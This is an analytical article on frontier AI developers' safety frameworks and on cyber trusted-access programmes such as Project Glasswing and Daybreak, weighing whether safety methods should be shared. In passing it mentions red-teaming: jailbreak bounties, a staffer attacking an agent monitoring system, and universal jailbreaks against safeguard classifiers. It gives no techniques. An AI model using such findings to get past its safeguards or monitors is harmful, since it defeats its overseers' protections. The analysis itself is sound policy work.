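# Shared and proprietary safety protocols for dangerous AI capabilities, and how they can exclude competitors

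## What a safety protocol is and what owning one means

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some of these models' abilities are both useful and hazardous. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it, and a model that knows laboratory biology well could help someone build a weapon. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, through misuse or because people lose control of the model. A safety protocol is the full set of tests, thresholds, safeguards, security measures and access rules that applies to such a capability.

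METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these protocols in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

A safety protocol helps determine who may use the most capable models and on what terms, so it affects business as well as safety. A customer that a developer turns away may also be a competitor. A protocol is proprietary if one developer writes it, applies it and can change it alone. It is shared if several developers, or a public body, hold its rules, methods or decisions in common. Many protocols are partly proprietary and partly shared, because "owning" a rule can mean several things.

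### The parts of a protocol

A protocol works as a chain of conditions. The developer writes down a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to count as dangerous. It then runs evaluations, tests meant to bring out the most the model can do, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, the protocol requires stronger protections. Some limit what people can do with the running model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and adding safeguard classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block or reroute those they judge dangerous. Others protect the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can run the model without any safeguards. An access rule determines who can use which version. A halting condition commits the developer to stop the release, or even the training,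 if the protections are not ready.

METR compared the twelve published policies and counted how many contain each element.

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Set timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 |
| Security of the weights | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
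| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |

Classifiers and access rules have no separate row because METR treats both as safeguards on the deployed model. A company is counted in a row if its framework includes that element at all, which is a low bar. For example, Naver, the South Korean internet company, is counted in the last row for a general promise to keep its framework up to date.

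The contents under the common headings also vary a good deal. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that automates either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Amazon asks whether the model would let someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive operations find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, included a tenfold fall in the cost to an expert attacker of discovering an unknown flaw. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared (2.2) set no cyber threshold and promised continuing assessment instead; METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. Two developers could therefore test equally capable models honestly and reach different verdicts.

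### Four meanings of ownership

Asking who owns a protocol means asking at least four questions: who writes the rule, who applies it to a given case, who may see and reuse the methods, and who can change the rule or overrule a decision. The table answers these questions for four kinds of owner. Its last row covers only the two public instruments that METR presents alongside the company policies, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

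| Owner | Writes the rule | Applies it | Sees and reuses the methods | Changes or overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Yes | Yes, through senior executives or the board | Yes | Yes |
| Industry group | Contributes common practice | No | What members choose to send | No |
| Independent auditor | Offers drafts, helps build tests | Tests and comments | Some, under confidentiality | No |
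| Government | Requires that a rule exist | Receives reports | Summaries and reports | Can fine a breach (California) |

Companies write part of the protocols in the government row. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It then leaves each large developer to write its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose that risk. The EU code similarly lets signatories define their own risk tiers, though the tiers must be measurable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Because the developer writes the framework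 and may revise it, the fine also gives it some reason to promise less.

Auditors can see much of a developer's safety work, but they don't make decisions about it. METR's *Featured Research* page labels its evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships with the developer, and those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as done with no company involvement. This is probably because DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's consent to examine the inside of a closed model. With consent, an evaluator can test a developer's systems in depth. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities, though it was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do about them.

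The main industry group in these policies is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. Microsoft commits to developing best practices through it, and Anthropic commits to telling it about worrying biological or chemical capabilities. In the policy passages that METR collected, no company gives the Forum a say in whether to release a model or serve a customer.

Companies keep almost all of the power to change their own protocols. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its protocol, the Preparedness Framework, after its model Astra came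 near the "Critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI had said in the existing version to expect an update before any model reached that level, so the rewrite broke no promise, but the company was still changing the rules for crossing a threshold that its own model was approaching.

### A start-up asks for a model that finds flaws

Suppose a small company that checks other firms' software for weaknesses asks OpenAI for a capable model with the usual cyber restrictions lowered. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a real product in this area, GPT-6 Cyber, under 5 November 2026. OpenAI presents it as an advance in cybersecurity agents. The answers below follow version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Named access programmes, which the next section covers, can add their own terms.

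OpenAI set the test and the threshold at which the model counts as dangerous. Its Safety Advisory Group approved the account of possible attacks on which that threshold is based. An outside laboratory may have run some of the evaluations, but only if OpenAI judged that the release needed outside testing.

OpenAI also refuses, and can do so at two points. A classifier may automatically block the start-up's prompt while an engineer is working, or whoever vets applicants may decline to give the firm the less restricted version. Stelling and colleagues describe restricting access to trusted users as one of the framework's three aims for safeguards against misuse, along with resisting attempts to trick the model and monitoring its use.

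The start-up can learn only in general terms why it still faces restrictions. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each category of risk and its reasons for deploying the model. That would explain why the model has restrictions, but not why this applicant failed to get them lifted. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, but the commitments that METR quotes don't give customers that right.

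OpenAI also controls whether a decision is reversed. Its leadership makes all final decisions under the framework, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI wrote those powers for decisions about releasing whole models, and a board committee seems unlikely to reopen one rejected application. METR could publish a criticism. California could fine OpenAI for breaching its framework, but turning a customer away probably wouldn't be a breach.

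The start-up can then try another developer, which might well answer differently. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed it to share a less restricted model with trusted users if it set criteria for choosing them and showed that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and retained logs, gave equivalent assurance. xAI said in 2025 that independent testers had found its models worse than a human professional at realistic attacks, and it relied on its ordinary refusal policy.

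A protocol can be shared in one respect and still leave a firm excluded. If an industry group wrote the threshold but OpenAI still vetted applicants, the start-up would know the test, but OpenAI would still decide whether to admit it. If an outside panel heard appeals but OpenAI kept its tests secret, the start-up could appeal but would have little basis for its case.

### Sharing a method and sharing a capability

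Sharing a safety method is different from sharing a dangerous capability. A safety method is something such as the wording of a threshold, the design of an evaluation, a technique for building classifiers, or a checklist for vetting users. A rival that receives one can better test or restrain its own model. A dangerous capability is something the model can do, and a developer shares it by giving someone the weights or the use of the model without safeguards. Developers sometimes resist openness by arguing that dangerous things should not spread, and critics sometimes reply that safety should not be a trade secret. Both can be right, because the developers are often talking about capabilities and the critics about methods.

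Those two ways of sharing a capability differ in how far the developer can reverse them. METR notes that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Anyone who receives the weights can remove the safeguards. When a vetted customer instead uses a less restricted model on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor the use and end it.

Companies already share methods to some extent. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, presumes one of its models is below a threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have clearly placed below that threshold. This spares G42 a costly evaluation but depends on someone else having published results. METR also offers draft frameworks that any company may copy, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier.

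Safety methods and dangerous capabilities sometimes overlap. Readers can learn something about weapons from a full set of weapons questions with graded model answers, and a detailed description of a classifier helps people get round it. Some secrecy about methods is therefore justified on safety grounds alone, but an outsider cannot easily tell which. OpenAI reserves the right to redact its published results where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". A missing passage looks the same whether it was removed to protect OpenAI's market position or to protect the public.

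### How much discretion developers keep

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI framework that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. One researcher first scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

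Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The absolute scores are less informative than the comparison among companies, because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to build such systems. A company that adopted the best provisions from across the twelve frameworks would score 51% overall and 75% in governance, where the median is 20%. Most developers have therefore not adopted oversight arrangements that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

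The figures on independent oversight are the ones that bear on ownership:

- Nine of the twelve scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic clearly had one.
- OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. No other company scored above 25%.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit. (One passage of the paper says nine, but the individual scores it lists leave seven.)
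- G42 scored 90% on external audit and Anthropic 75%, though Anthropic's reviewers check whether it followed its procedures and not whether the results were safe.
- All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The last of these matters most for anyone who hopes that auditors will make up for a developer's control of its own rule.

Developers can also give themselves more discretion by changing a protocol's wording. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and replaced a commitment to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it may notify them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification. Anthropic made a larger change in version 3 of its protocol, in February 2026,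 by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. But it published its reasons at length, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in a later revision of their paper.

The study warrants caution. Frameworks lose points for phrases such as "may consider", so the low totals partly restate the finding about discretion and are not separate support for it. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall and received several of the highest governance scores. Some of the study's judgements are also disputable. The paper finds no measurable standard for safeguards in any framework, yet xAI had set itself a limit of answering fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry questions.

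Above all, the authors scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a company post from November, describes pauses in internal training, a model (GPT-6.1 Astra) held back until it meets the company's standards, and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. If that account is accurate, OpenAI used its discretion cautiously, at some disadvantage to itself. The same post states that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. The arrangement it describes gives no one outside OpenAI the power to decide.

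## Access programmes run by a single developer

Developers use this discretion most directly in trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one for cybersecurity, and both rebuilt theirs more than once during 2026. Anthropic started with a short list of partners it had chosen, and by October it was taking applications from individuals. OpenAI started with an identity check for individuals and later limited its stronger models to narrower tiers of users.

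### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because an attacker with the same model could have found these flaws too, Anthropic first gave it to a group of defenders so that they could repair their software before similar models spread.

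Anthropic chose most of the members, though maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. It named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Members ran the model on their own code and on open-source code, and were to share their findings with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

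In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained its choices only in general terms, writing that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations wanting to join had lobbied the company for the previous two months.

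On 6 October Anthropic opened applications for access to the Mythos models by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then lowered safeguards only on less capable models. It also split the programme into three tiers, and Glasswing members are moving to the highest.

The start-up that tests other firms' software would need the middle tier, Red Team Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that one established credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw, is enough evidence for a testing firm. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. A talented six-month-old firm with no credential therefore has to wait. Applicants must also attest to a list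 of security controls, including background checks on staff.

Approval then covers only the start-up's own systems. To serve clients, the start-up needs a second approval for each service it offers. Under the usual form of this approval, its staff operate the model and clients see only finished, reviewed work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

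### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity met fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. They submitted a photo of a government document, which the company Persona processed, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

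OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with an example. A user asks for a working attack on a publicly known flaw to check that a repair holds. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The user then asks for a test against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 refuses even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the tool for the live target and tries it on the local test server. Requests to steal passwords or deploy malware stay blocked. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so at that point the higher tier mostly expanded what users were permitted to do.

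In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a suite of security products, with early partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks (Engadget, *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*). Trusted access became part of the suite, and in August OpenAI set out two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It also named 16 firms in a partner programme that month, including consultancies such as Accenture and PwC and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Partners may use the models in products and services they sell, but they keep control of the models and don't pass them on to customers.

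This is how the tiers of both companies stood at the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Open to | Work it is meant for | Strong models with lowered safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
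| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but normally not GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

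The models in the last column don't behave alike from tier to tier, because Anthropic lowers the safeguards further at each step.

OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. It applies a looser standard to organisations, weighing identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The start-up could apply for Daybreak Red to test clients' systems with their permission. It could not build the model into a product for customers unless OpenAI also admitted it to the partner programme. For that programme, OpenAI contacts firms whose work it considers "a good fit".

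### Payment, monitoring and appeal

Approved users normally pay for what they use, and each company chooses whom to subsidise. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members were to pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million credit fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

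OpenAI's subsidy is nominally much larger. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, to be used over six months, starting in the United States. OpenAI gives priority to organisations with few security resources, including water utilities, local governments and community banks. The subsidy consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Its real cost to OpenAI therefore depends on what the service costs to run. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, says that applying does not guarantee funding or access to a model. US government bodies pay half price for Daybreak Blue and the standard price for Red.

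Both companies monitor what approved users do. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, except from organisations with an exemption. It promises to record every time a person looks at this traffic and not to train models on it. OpenAI doesn't automatically offer Daybreak users zero data retention, which means keeping no copy of a customer's requests. Security firms therefore give up some confidentiality, since their requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their clients' systems.

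An applicant who fails has little recourse at either company. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At OpenAI, a customer can ask the support team to review a blocked request that was clearly defensive, but OpenAI states that support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind the result. The service is also unavailable in some regions. Neither company's rules provide for an outside appeal.

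### One model in two forms

On 9 June, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. It released the same underlying model to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation (training another model on its answers). If a classifier is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards.

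Both forms cost the same, $10 and $50 per million tokens, so a firm outside the programme could not get the cyber functions by paying more.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch too much. It reported that they fire in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate must be far higher for a security firm, because its ordinary work is what the cyber classifier is designed to detect. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that some legitimate security work might get routed away from Fable 5. An outside firm was buying Opus 4.8 for that work.

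OpenAI gets a similar result with a setting, Daybreak, instead of a second product name. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it had rated the model Critical for cyber capability. The public and most Blue users get the model with standard safeguards. An organisation with Red approval can switch Daybreak on for a request, and the same model then refuses less often. Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation can also do this with GPT-6 Astra, but for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra they need Red approval themselves. GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model, and an organisation needs both Red and a further approval to use it.

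The two-form release gives the public most of a strong model while the developer withholds the hazardous part. This is better than withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did in April. It also lets the developer choose freely what to withhold, and change that choice without building anything new.

### How well the case for developer control holds up

There are good reasons to let the developer decide who gets the less restricted version of its model. The developer has tested the model, and it can act within days, cut off a user who misbehaves, and limit how many people know the details of unrepaired flaws. A public body would struggle to match this, at least at first.

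Anthropic knew its model better than anyone else in April, when almost nobody outside the company had used it. But outsiders learned things about the safeguards that Anthropic had missed in its own tests. Before the release of Fable 5, external testers in Anthropic's bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute then made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. A developer that knows its model well may still not know which hospitals or water plants run vulnerable software, and a good access decision requires both kinds of knowledge.

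Developers have launched access programmes quickly but vetted applicants more slowly. Anthropic had Glasswing running with about 50 organisations on the day it announced the model, and OpenAI responded within a week. The second group of Glasswing members, however, waited eight weeks for an announcement. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but it says high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Specialized Access has no target. Firms that are waiting or have been rejected care more about the speed of vetting than the speed of the launch.

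A developer can revoke access to a model as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue after it found a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and told them to reapply. The developer doesn't always make the decision. In June, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after a US government order. Users who lose access still know about any flaws they have already found. Developers also sometimes see less of what customers do when those customers reach a model through another company's cloud. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety alerts, so Anthropic admits only organisations with a data retention exemption there.

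The claim about restricting access to a few hands has held up worst. It was doubtful from the start, because Anthropic accidentally made public a draft post about Mythos in March, before it had announced the model (Fortune, 2026). The draft described the model's abilities but did not contain the model or any of the flaws, so the damage was probably small. Anthropic was more careful with the flaws. For many that had not yet been fixed, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that the company can later use to prove what it knew without revealing it now.

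The number of people with access has still grown steadily, as Anthropic wanted. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra three months later. This kind of secrecy gives defenders a head start of months, which may well be enough to justify a closed programme at launch but is a poor reason to keep it closed afterwards.

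### Gaps, advantages and missing reasons

The most developed case against private control is in a 2026 paper from Aspen Digital, the technology policy arm of the Aspen Institute. Its four authors argue that no individual company should decide who gets advanced access. They compare access to cyber models with the early years of software security, when researchers and vendors had no agreed way to handle a newly found flaw. All four work for Comcast, the American cable and internet company, which is the kind of infrastructure operator that would gain from broader access. Communications was also one of the industries that Anthropic admitted it had not represented well in its first group. The authors therefore have an interest in the outcome, but readers can check their claims against what the companies did.

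They name three risks. One is that an ad hoc list will leave whole industries exposed, because no single company can see all the software that critical services depend on. Anthropic's own account supports this. It listed communications, power, water, healthcare and hardware as thinly represented in the first group, though all are obvious industries to include. Anthropic corrected the list within two months, and open applications have since reduced the problem, but a small water utility may still lack the staff to apply or to use the access it gets. OpenAI's subsidy is meant to address that gap, but it came five months after large companies got started.

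The second risk, which the authors call market distortion and mistrust, matters most for competition. If a developer uses unclear criteria to choose which firms in an industry get a powerful tool, customers may move to those firms. The other firms can't tell whether they were excluded because of risk, relevance or relationships.

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the eleven partners Anthropic named in April and the sixteen OpenAI named in August. Their competitors Fortinet and Sophos appear only on OpenAI's list, though either could be among the organisations Anthropic did not name. Access is also worth advertising. A security trade site published an article, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026), about the admission of ArmorCode, a smaller vendor, to Anthropic's verification programme.

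The terms of use create a second advantage. OpenAI's partners may sell services built on its cyber models, while other approved firms may use them only internally. Both developers also sell their own security products. Since August, customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, Anthropic's own tool. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic argued that defenders could benefit from the model this way without exposing it to people who might misuse it. The argument is sound on security, but Anthropic now competes with start-ups it vets for access, and it sets the terms on which its own product reaches customers.

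None of this proves that either company picked partners to hurt anyone. Anthropic's first list included Google, which develops its own frontier models, and that counts against the idea that Anthropic was simply shutting out rivals. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also had commercial ties to Anthropic, since they sell its models through their clouds. The Aspen paper does not measure any lost sales. It shows how an advantage could arise, and the partner lists show that the conditions for one exist.

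The third risk is that, without coordination, models find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. The companies largely agree with their critic on this. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and the company wrote in June that the bottleneck was now in verifying, disclosing and repairing them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that a project working with open-source maintainers had identified 1,885 issues and written 661 repairs, of which 458 were accepted, so about a quarter of the issues had led to an accepted repair. Some of the rest may not have been real flaws, since the count includes findings that still needed checking. It isn't clear that private control causes the backlog. A public body that admitted more users could make it worse unless it also paid for repairs.

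In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting users and grading their access. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in stages. Her objection is about accountability. She asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what those excluded can do about it. She also fears that a company with only its own private rules will be easier for a government to pressure, because it negotiates alone and cannot point to a common standard.

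Anthropic has since partly answered the question about criteria. Its October rules set out fairly exactly what a testing firm should prepare, which the Glasswing announcements never did. OpenAI's rules are exact for individuals but vague for organisations. Neither company has done much about recourse. A rejected applicant can improve its evidence and reapply, but it may have to guess which part fell short.

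### What the companies promised in April

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic presented themselves as opposites. OpenAI wrote that it wanted clear, objective criteria and did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". At the end of the month Gold reported for CNN, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, that OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted government bodies at every level. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told her that the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". Anthropic defended a slower, more cautious rollout as the way to restrain an arms race with hackers.

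OpenAI kept the part of its promise about how many would get access. It admitted thousands of people early, approved every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue, and offered subsidies to the small organisations that Baker had said it should not neglect. But it still decides who gets access, because it reviews the applications, sets the tiers and picks the partners. Taken at face value, Baker's statement therefore doesn't describe the programme, though she may have meant only that the company would take guidance from the White House, as she also said.

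Anthropic's caution lasted about two months in its strict form. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level capabilities generally. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. The two statements can be read as consistent, though they sound contradictory. The 2 June post asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and those of Fable 5 were strong but blunt. They mainly handed cyber questions to a weaker model, rather than making Fable 5's own cyber abilities safe for the public.

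By December the two companies had partly changed places. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which provides a Mythos model with lowered cyber safeguards. The same researcher can get lowered safeguards from OpenAI on GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra, because lowered safeguards on Astra require Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. OpenAI said in November that it was working to change this. Of the two, only Anthropic involves an outsider in some of its decisions, reviewing every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body spanning the public and private sectors might eventually take over this kind of work, but its current rules give such a body no role.

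## The case for and against sharing safety methods

A developer could control who uses its strongest models and still share the methods behind its safeguards with competitors. Whether it should share them depends on how much protection the competitors would gain and on the drawbacks of sharing.

### The argument for sharing

The argument runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe caused by any developer's model harms everyone, including people who never used the model.
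2. Once one developer has built a safeguard, others can copy it at little cost.
3. A developer that keeps a safeguard to itself leaves the users of other models, and anyone those models could harm, without its protection.
4. So the developer should share it.

The claim about harm is convincing for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control, but weaker for smaller harms. If a model leaks a customer's records, most of the harm falls on the customer and the developer, so the developer already has a good reason to prevent leaks.

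Some safeguards cost competitors less to copy than others. In the post that introduced version 3 of its safety protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that some companies had adopted classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons, and that it had put its own safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Protecting a model's weights is much harder. Even a competitor that has read a security plan still has to hire the staff and rebuild its systems. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of weight security "currently not possible".

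The claim about exposure holds only if the other developers lack an equally good safeguard and would use this one if they had it. If both are true, the claim is stronger for misuse than it first appears, because someone refused by one model can try another. A safeguard on a single model may therefore protect almost nobody until competing models have a similar one.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that sharing not do more harm than it prevents. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that sharing does much more good than harm. He expects it to spread effective techniques faster, avoid duplicated work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. He also proposes joint testing, reports of near-misses and pooled computing power, which would help smaller developers test properly. These benefits are expected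 rather than measured. His main concern is that fear of antitrust law deters such cooperation.

### Objections

Developers may spend less on safeguards if sharing them makes it harder to earn the money back. Hospitals might pay more for a model that resists manipulation, but not if every competitor offers the same protection a month later. Patents address the same problem for inventions. Anthropic's experience is some evidence against this worry. The company hoped from the start that others would copy its policy, and it still built the classifiers because the policy required them. But this is Anthropic's own account of its motives, and it is unclear whether the company would have spent more if it had expected to keep the results to itself.

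Publication can also help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want developers to be much more open, but they accept that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media, since people could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer fixed the flaw. This is a much weaker argument against telling competitors in confidence. Software companies have been able to share flaws confidentially since 1988, when the CERT/CC coordination centre began taking reports and working with the affected vendors on repairs before publishing. Confidential sharing still carries some risk, because each additional recipient might leak.

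Finally, if all developers used the same safeguard, such as a classifier, anyone who found a way around it could get past it on every developer's models. Separate safeguards reduce this risk only if they have different weaknesses, and they may not, since some jailbreaks transfer from one developer's model to another's. One study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

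### Two developers and one safeguard

To weigh these objections, suppose that two developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that a safeguard cuts a developer's chance to 0.5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the product of the two developers' chances of avoiding one.

- With no safeguard, the chance is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or 3.96%.
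- If one developer has the safeguard and keeps it, the chance is 1 − (0.98 × 0.995), or 2.49%.
- If both use it, the chance is 1 − (0.995 × 0.995), or 1.00%.

The second developer's copy cuts the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, as much as the original did, and it probably costs far less.

A shared safeguard removes 2.96 points of risk, compared with 1.47 for an exclusive one. Developers may be less likely to invent safeguards if they must share them, but sharing is still better on average unless it cuts the chance of invention by more than about half. With more developers, the cut would have to be larger to make sharing worse.

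The same method applies to publishing a safeguard, which may help attackers weaken it. If the safeguard would otherwise cut each developer's risk to 0.5%, sharing it is still better than keeping it secret as long as publication leaves that risk below about 1.25%. Publication would have to destroy half of the safeguard's value before secrecy became the better choice.

To test the objection about common failure, give each safeguard a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it useless.

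| Arrangement | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance that both developers are unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| One developer keeps its safeguard, the other has none | 2.64% | 10% |
| Both use the same safeguard | 1.29% | 10% |
| Each has its own, with independent flaws | 1.30% | 1% |

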